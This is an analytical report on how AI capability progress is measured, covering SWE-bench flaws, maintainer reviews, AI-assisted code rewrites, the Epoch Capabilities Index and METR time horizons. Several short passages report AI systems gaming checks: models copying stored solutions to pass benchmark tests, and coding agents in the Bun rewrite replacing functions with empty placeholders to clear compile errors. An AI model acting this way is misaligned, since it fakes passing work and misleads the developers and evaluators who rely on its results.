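OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the unsolved tasks were still unfair. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved all the others would score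 about 84%. The slowdown in scores near 80% is therefore weak evidence about the models' abilities. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The second reason is memorisation, since the projects and their fixes are public and models train on them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the bug report and the exact fix for the Django username task, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled an option from Django's release notes that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't.

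OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after finding that about 30% of the tasks were broken, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

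If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and cheating may explain passes on others. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solution from the project's stored history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A rise of 57 points in eight months is too large to dismiss, but nobody can say how much of it came from better programming. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests from scratch.

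### What maintainers would accept

Even a fair test only checks whether code works. Maintainers also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions, because they have to work with it later.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing who or what had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, although their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided the AI models' approval rates by 68% in its estimate, to allow for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are.

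Some fixes were rejected for style. Others passed the tests but broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after the first review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, but it thinks the gap may help explain why AI slowed experienced developers down in its early-2025 trial.

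The approval rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was about 4 points a year and could easily be due to chance. There were also signs that code quality improved. Claude Opus 4 mostly turned outright failures into working but untidy code, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly made the code tidier. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is the newest model in the review.

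Microsoft tried Copilot's agent for ten months from May 2025 on the core code of .NET, its platform for running programs. The agent opened 878 pull requests, and the team merged 535, or 67.9% of those it had decided on. The figure for Microsoft's own engineers was 87.1%. The agent's merge rate was therefore 78% of the engineers' rate, much higher than the half that METR found using the same calculation. But engineers chose which tasks to give the agent and could ask it for changes before deciding whether to merge its work.

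### Rewriting whole programs

Software companies have traditionally avoided rewriting working programs. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called doing so the worst strategic mistake a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). Users gain nothing during a rewrite, and the old program keeps changing. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months can take more than two years.

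In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate all of Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust rejects many such mistakes before a program can run.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes his part as designing and watching the process. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece, and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

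The first complete version produced about 16,000 errors when the agents tried to compile it into a runnable program. Some agents undid one another's work, and others got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders. Sumner generally responded by changing the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself. He merged the new version once it passed all of Bun's tests, with none skipped or deleted. Those tests make over a million individual checks.

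The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a Claude model before its release, so he had an interest in a good result. But there is outside evidence that the new version works. Anthropic put it into its coding product, Claude Code, in June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found traces of it in his copy.

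The rewrite also introduced 19 known bugs, since fixed, mostly in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a single line performed an action and checked its result. Rust removes that kind of check from the finished product to make it run faster, and this removed the action too. The code worked in the developers' own test builds because those keep such checks.

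GitHub used AI to help move the software that runs Copilot's agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. It did this piece by piece and kept releasing new versions throughout. The rewrite took 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). If those pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. That is too much for anyone to read closely, so GitHub must have relied heavily on automated tests.

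Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, questions headlines that credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. One engineer drove most of it, but a team backed him, and the $120,000 excludes salaries. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

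In 2021, before AI agents, the software company Sentry converted 95,000 lines from JavaScript to TypeScript. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* estimates the cost at $2–4 million.

| Job | Size | Time | People | AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, 2021 | 95,000 lines | 18 months | About 10 engineers | – |
| Bun, 2026 | 535,496 lines of old code | 11 days | 1 supervising engineer | $165,000 |
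| GitHub, 2026 | Over 800,000 lines of new code | 14.5 weeks | 1 lead engineer and a team | $120,000 |

If anything, the table understates the change, because Sentry's conversion was the easier kind, since TypeScript is JavaScript with added type labels. Smaller jobs have become almost routine at Anthropic. Anthropic says individual developers there moved ten code packages in a month, and that one of them turned a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend.

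Translating an existing program is about the best case for an agent, though, because the old program fully defines what the new one should do, and its tests can be used to check the result. An agent building a new product has no existing program or tests to work from, and somebody has to decide what the product is for.

### Before and after December 2023

On SWE-bench, nearly all the progress since 2012 came in the last three years. The share is about 98%, measured from Claude 2's 2% to the 80.9% on the Verified set. It is that high largely because the test appeared only two months before the period began, and almost any earlier system would have scored zero. The 2% also understates what models could do at the time. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 later solved about 22% of the Verified tasks with SWE-agent, and using that as the starting point would reduce the share to 72%.

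On HumanEval, which is two years older, at most 9% of the improvement came in the last three years. A simple average of the two benchmarks would put that share between 40% and 53%, so the test scores alone don't establish the three-year claim, even for programming.

The evidence comes from real work rather than tests invented for AI. Programmers were fixing bugs and rewriting programs long before 2012, and companies knew roughly what both cost. In December 2023, AI could write a good short function but could hardly ever fix a reported bug in a large program. By the middle of 2026, it could translate half a million lines of code in 11 days with one engineer in charge. The published jobs show that such work was possible, and no system of 2023 came close to it. However, companies chose to announce these successes, so they don't show how often such attempts fail.

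Weighting the two benchmarks equally would also be hard to defend, because it would count a ten-line exercise the same as a bug in a 400,000-line program and ignore jobs like Bun's. Any weighting that reflects how programmers spend their time puts well over half of the gain after December 2023. Research mathematics changed just as sharply, but the evidence there is a short list of famous problems. The evidence in programming also includes hundreds of ordinary changes that maintainers accepted, so programming is the strongest case for the three-year claim.

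## Indices that combine many benchmarks

HumanEval and SWE-bench give different results for coding largely because SWE-bench is much harder. An index is meant to account for such differences by estimating how hard each test is and placing all tests and models on one scale. The most widely used is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI.

### How overlapping tests become one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. It describes each model by one number, its capability $C$, and each benchmark by two, its difficulty $D$ and its slope $\alpha$. The expected score is

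$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The score levels off near 100% for models well above that point and near zero for models well below it. The slope sets how quickly the score climbs in between. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallow slope.

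Suppose two models have taken two tests between them, with one result missing:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 12% |
| Newer model | – | 88% |

The older model scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. We can set both values to 0 and assume that both tests have a slope of 1. The older model's 12% on the hard test is $\sigma(-2)$, so that test is 2 units above the older model. The newer model's 88% on the hard test is $\sigma(2)$, so the newer model is 2 units above the test and 4 above the older model. The missing result, the newer model's score on the easy test, should therefore be $\sigma(4)$, or 98%.

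But the hard test's slope of 1 was a guess. If it were 2, the same scores would put the hard test at 1 and the newer model at 2, and the gap between the models would be half as large. Giving the newer model the easy test would show which slope is right, because it should score 98% if the slope is 1 and 88% if it is 2. The method therefore needs many models that have taken both older and newer tests. A few percentage points near the top of an old test can also change the result a lot, and errors in the answer key can lower a model's score by about as much.

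Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of their 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks. To estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, they adjusted them all together to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a mild penalty for extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates or information about computing power, so it doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better.

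The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. It also publishes a curve for each benchmark that shows the expected result at any index score.

A single number per model summarises the benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that the fitted numbers accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and several of them scoring lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

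The newest models' scores also vary by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on an index built only from mathematics benchmarks and 164 on one built only from software engineering benchmarks, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. If a model's scores in two subjects can differ by six points, the mix of subjects in the index affects how fast AI appears to progress.

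### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI has tested whether the best score on the index rose steadily. Its first analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and used the 17 that set a record on release. It compared one straight line with two lines that meet at a break, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the break. The date that fit best was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

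With only 17 data points, the date and the size of the change are both uncertain. Epoch AI repeatedly drew new samples from its data and refitted the lines. In the middle 90% of these trials, the break fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and the later pace was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. Two lines fit better than one in 80–90% of the trials on standard measures that correct for the advantage of having more parameters to adjust.

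Ho and colleagues used a similar procedure and found nearly the same thing, a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024. When they tested the procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag a possible change for further study.

The record scores in Epoch AI's first analysis did not simply rise slowly and then quickly. The yearly rates below are calculated from the scores and release dates in its table.

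| Period | Record at start and end | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | Gopher (104.0) to GPT-4 (125.8) | 21.8 | 17 |
| March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4 (125.8) to Claude 3 Opus (126.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| February 2024 to November 2025 | Claude 3 Opus (126.6) to Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 27.4 | 16 |

On these figures, progress was about as fast before GPT-4 as it has been since early 2024, and the low average before the break comes largely from one flat year. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals at launch and led the index for about a year. Since then the top model has changed 17 times, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The first row is the least certain, because early models' scores are based on few tests. Gopher, a DeepMind language model, has a 90% range of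 82 to 110. Even if its score were 110, progress up to GPT-4 would have been about 12 points a year.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a second comparison, of reasoning models with other models. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best of them have gained 14 points a year. The best models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. The trend line for reasoning models was also already almost 5 points above the other line on the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

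The flat year also affects this comparison, because the slower trend starts with GPT-4. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the record for models without reasoning training rose about 11 points, from 126.5 to 137.6. Compared with that later year, reasoning training looks like a sudden jump followed by slightly faster growth, rather than a doubling of the pace.

### Eight curves and four measures

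Comparing one line with two leaves out other possibilities, such as progress that speeds up gradually. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves. Three were made of straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a line with at most one break. The other five could bend upwards, ranging from one that steepened very slowly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

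A complicated curve can follow past results closely and still predict badly, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, used it to predict the later ones and measured the errors. Then they added one more result and repeated the process. Their main measure was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff.

They did this for four measures of capability:

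- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model writes code for machine-learning problems.

On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some of the bending curves predicted almost as well, so the test is stronger evidence that progress sped up than for any particular rate or shape. The conclusion also held when the researchers filled in the days between releases so that a run of small, frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

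WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI offers two possible reasons. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on work under such limits. The results also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

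The report warns that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have deliberately worked to improve their models. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up. The three measures also overlap, because the ECI includes FrontierMath and two of the other benchmarks in the mathematics index. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

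### What share of the gain is recent

When the three-year window began in December 2023, GPT-4 still led the index with a score of 126.2. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, a gain of 36 points. Those 36 points are more than half of the gain since the 2012 ImageNet contest only if AI gained fewer than 36 points in the 11.2 years before the window, or less than about 3.2 a year.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 raises the recent gain to about 40 points and the limit to about 3.6 a year. Part of that increase may come from refitting the index, because GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1 in Epoch AI's September data but has 162 in Lee's comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. If they are on Epoch AI's trend line, which reaches 169 in early December, the shares in the last column below rise by one or two percentage points.

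The earliest pace Epoch AI has measured is 6 or 8 points a year, depending on the analysis. Extending those rates back to 2012 gives the following shares.

| Assumed pace, 2012–2023 | Gain before December 2023 | Recent share, up to Claude Fable 5 | Recent share, up to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 points a year | 36 points | 50% | 53% |
| 6 points a year | 67 points | 35% | 37% |
| 8 points a year | 90 points | 29% | 31% |

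So the three-year claim would be false on this index, unless progress before 2023 was only about half as fast as the slowest pace Epoch AI has measured. But this calculation is only an illustration, because the index has no data for most of the period in the table. The standard index starts in 2023, and for its first analysis Epoch AI could extend it back only to December 2021, because only two models from 2019 and 2020 had enough results.

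Another estimate of the share doesn't assume a pace. The lowest-scoring language model in Epoch AI's September table is StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from April 2023, with 54 points and a 90% range of 33 to 72. A system from 2012 would surely have done no better on these tests. If so, at least 72 points of progress came before December 2023, or at least 54 if the model's true score is at the top of its range. The last three years would then account for at most 36% of the gain, or 42% in the second case.

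This argument depends on the weakest part of the scale, the bottom. Where the logistic curve is nearly flat, a difference of one or two percentage points in a score can correspond to a large difference in capability. In the extended index, the small model OPT-1.3B scores 50, with a range from 10 to 119, which extends from almost no ability to the level of GPT-3.5. AlexNet, the starting point in 2012, has no definite place on the scale. It can't read a question, so it would score zero on every test, and because the logistic curve never quite reaches zero, any sufficiently low number would fit that result.

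The recent share is better defined for the years the index covers. The record score rose by about 60 points between December 2021 and GPT-6 Astra, and 65–70% of that gain came after December 2023. At a constant rate of progress, about 60% would have come after that date. The actual share is only slightly larger because gains were also fast in 2022 and early 2023.

### What fixes the size of a point

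All of these shares assume that a point at 60 represents as much progress as a point at 160. Lewis argues that AI capability has no known interval scale, and he thinks this equality is imposed by the logistic curve rather than measured. On a test with a slope of 1, rises from 50% to 88% and from 88% to 98% each count as 2 units of capability. With a straight line, the first rise would count for almost four times as much as the second. He compares this to IQ, where the test's designers choose the spacing of the scores.

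In principle, the results could show which curve is right. Chess organisations changed the curve behind their ratings because weaker players won more often than the old one predicted. For AI benchmarks, the curves would differ mainly at very high and very low scores, where the results are noisy. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted as well as the logistic curve. This is reassuring about the order of the models, but it also means the scores don't determine the spacing between them.

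Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the broad trend. He thinks a more serious problem is the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the method can still rank models but can't measure the distances between them. Teachers face a similar difficulty when they combine tests for different school years into one scale. Depending on the method, children's learning seems to speed up or slow down as they get older.

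In a version of the index that includes earlier models, Ho and colleagues put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about 1.6 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, or that the scores of early models are unreliable. Lewis attributes the sizes of the gaps to the method and says they needn't match anything else.

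His other main objection is that the tests change along with the models. If capability growth slowed while each new test covered a narrower range of difficulty, scores would still rise quickly on one test after another, and progress could look steady. The fitted slopes are supposed to correct for this, but they can do so only if every test follows the same curve.

Lewis thinks something of this kind may explain the 2024 acceleration. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills their training improves. As those tests came to make up more of the index, "general capability" increasingly meant what the new models did best. He reran the published code and found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which fits this account.

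He cautions that this is not proof. The slopes would look the same if the new tests did separate models more sharply and the index had correctly allowed for that. Most results also come from recent models, which tend to score near the top of old tests, where a slope is hard to estimate. He also had to look up some of the benchmarks' release dates himself.

### What the checks rule out

Ho and colleagues tested the index in several ways. In one test, they refitted it 100 times with randomly chosen sets of benchmarks, and the pace of progress hardly changed. The median pace was 0.54 of their original units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64, so no small group of benchmarks is responsible for the trend. But a random selection from a collection that leans towards mathematics and reasoning will usually lean the same way, so this test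 doesn't address Lewis's objection.

They also looked for signs that companies train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared those for which at least one large developer had published results with those for which none had. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the first group, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and could easily be due to chance. This is fairly good evidence against crude gaming of individual tests, but the comparison can't detect a broader bias, in which developers and test-writers concentrate on the same skills.

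WeirdML comes closest to a check on that bias, because it is a single test whose content stayed the same while the models changed. Its scores showed no break, which Lewis treats as partial support for his account. Epoch AI attributes the lack of a break to developers not having trained their models for that kind of work. The two accounts differ on whether the acceleration elsewhere was real, but under either one, a 2024 break in the index is poor evidence that AI sped up at everything.

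A stronger test would need many models scored on the same old and new benchmarks. Costa's audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, which covers results up to 12 August 2026, shows how rare such overlap is. Of the 62 AI systems he collected, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems with freely available weights had a compute estimate but no time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate. Seven systems are too few to work out how much of the progress came from computing power.

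The old and new tests also had few systems in common. Seven systems had results on two successive versions of METR's test, and six had results on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Samples that small can reliably detect only large distortions, of about 25%, in the conversion between scales. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 shared systems. In the ECI, a 25% distortion between older and newer tests could account for a noticeable part of a 1.9-fold acceleration.

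The audit doesn't test the ECI, which pools far more models and so has more information than any single pair of tests. Costa also chose the 62 systems for their relevance and didn't aim for a complete list. His clearest finding is that few organisations produce the evidence. Of the audit's 71 numerical results, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, and repeated results from one programme can all share the same error. Epoch AI's test of four measures has a similar weakness, since Epoch AI compiled three of them and METR produced the fourth.

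*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index with better-founded estimates of uncertainty. Those estimates can show how far a model's score might move if the formula is right, but they cannot show whether equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability. A high score also does not guarantee that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

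## The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in hours of human work, a familiar unit, whereas a point on Epoch AI's index has no meaning outside the index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

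A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

### Timing people and testing agents

Since January 2026 METR has used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 are single steps of programming work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Among the longer tasks, according to The Decoder, training a classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberately misleading inputs takes about four hours. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one of the longest tasks, writing code that matches payments from different time zones and currencies without processing any twice. Its recorded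 length is 23 hours 37 minutes.

METR measures a task's length by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours ($\sqrt{1 \times 4}$), whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. METR estimates the length of some tasks because it has no reliable human times for them.

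METR next connects the model to a harness and runs it on every task, currently six times. Each run passes or fails. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length in human time, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses. The fit chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The chance of success is 50% when $t$ equals $h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines the 80% horizon:

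$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the first published estimates for the model were 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and only 27 minutes at 80%. These values imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third.

The curve averages over tasks that can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

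### From two seconds to sixteen hours

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 h 46 min |
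| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

The rows from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 use the set of tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. On the original set, GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

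Intervals this wide make small differences between models meaningless. One of the measure's main developers at METR (2026) wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He cares more about the slope of the trend, which a twofold error barely affects because the horizons range from seconds to hours.

### How fast the horizon doubles

The original study found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time in recent years are shorter, partly because METR changed the tasks.

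| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It removed or revised tasks mainly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the new set, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes made the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two sets of models largely overlap. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also changed its testing software, but comparisons showed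 only small differences.

The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days partly because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023 and used their old results in both trends.

The evidence that the doubling time has shortened therefore depends partly on which tasks are used. On the original set, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 includes 196 days, so the faster pace could be chance. On the new set, the interval lies entirely below 196 days. Epoch AI's tests of different curves also favoured a faster trend for reasoning models.

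The table of horizons has the same flat stretch as Epoch AI's index, however. The horizon rose only from 3.5 to 5 minutes between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, then reached an hour within nine months. A trend measured from 2024 looks especially steep because it starts at the end of this flat stretch. The horizon doubled about every seven months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and about every four and a half months from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. That is still a speedup, but a much smaller one than a doubling every 89 days would suggest.

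Some of the jump from five minutes to an hour may also have been unusually easy. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the easier range in 2024, which probably explains part of the apparent acceleration that year.

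### The share since 2019

The horizon was about four minutes at the end of 2023, which is 120 times GPT-2's two seconds, or 6.9 doublings. It then grew 240-fold to Mythos Preview's 16 hours, or another 7.9 doublings. So 53% of the 14.8 doublings came after December 2023, compared with about a third if the horizon had doubled at a constant rate. Measured in hours, over 99% of the growth came in that period, because four minutes is less than half a percent of 16 hours.

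The 53% share is too close to half to settle whether most of the growth came in the last three years, even for 2019–2026. METR's author says the trend is unaffected by whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds, but the first value gives a recent share of 47% and the second 56%. If Mythos Preview's true horizon is 8 hours, the share is 50%. If the doublings between 2 and 30 minutes are excluded, which takes Fithian's result to its extreme, the share is 46%.

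Including models released since Mythos Preview would raise the share. Two more doublings by December 2026, at the recent pace of one every four months, would bring it to 59%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, cites a lower estimate by Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30–40 hours. If that refers to 50% success, the share is about 57%.

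But the series starts in February 2019, while the three-year claim covers progress since 2012. AlexNet doesn't fit on this scale, because no number of doublings leads from a horizon of zero to two seconds. Estimating what share of the progress since 2012 is recent therefore requires deciding how many doublings the progress from AlexNet to GPT-2 should count as. If it counts as more than one, the recent share up to Mythos Preview falls below half. If the horizon doubles twice more by December 2026, the earlier progress can count as up to three doublings before the recent share falls below half. Even three seems strangely few for more than six years of AI progress, though there is no good way to express image recognition in doublings of a programming horizon.

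The figure in hours easily supports the claim, but Lewis objects that treating hours as amounts of capability makes a single model update count for more than all earlier progress. For example, METR's estimate of the horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in under three months. On this scale, that one update added 6 hours 40 minutes, more than the 5 hours 20 minutes that all earlier AI progress had produced.

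The number of doublings fits Epoch AI's index fairly well. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The 36 points gained between December 2023 and June 2026 would then equal about seven doublings, close to the 7.9 calculated from METR's 50% horizons. The two measures are not independent, because both rely heavily on programming.

### Other kinds of work

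In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons on nine other benchmarks, which covered science questions, competition mathematics, video, computer use, simulated robot arms and self-driving. These estimates relied partly on published average scores and estimated task lengths, so they are rougher than those for METR's own tasks.

For science questions, mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. For visual computer use, where a model looks at a screen and clicks on it, horizons grew at a similar rate but were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. That gap is five to seven doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, computer use would trail programming by about two years.

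Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. At that rate it would grow about 3.5-fold in three years, whereas the horizon for METR's own tasks grew 240-fold in less time. Physical work could be even further behind. METR's author estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

The comparison is better evidence of exponential growth outside programming than of any single figure for AI in general. For some work, the time a person needs is also a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, although better-paid jobs should usually take longer. METR's author wrote that he still didn't know why there was no correlation.

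### How much the long horizons depend on the analysis

Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least reliable, because METR has few long tasks and has timed people on few of them. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, and only five of those have measured human times. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. METR therefore calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable and gives no precise figure for Mythos Preview.

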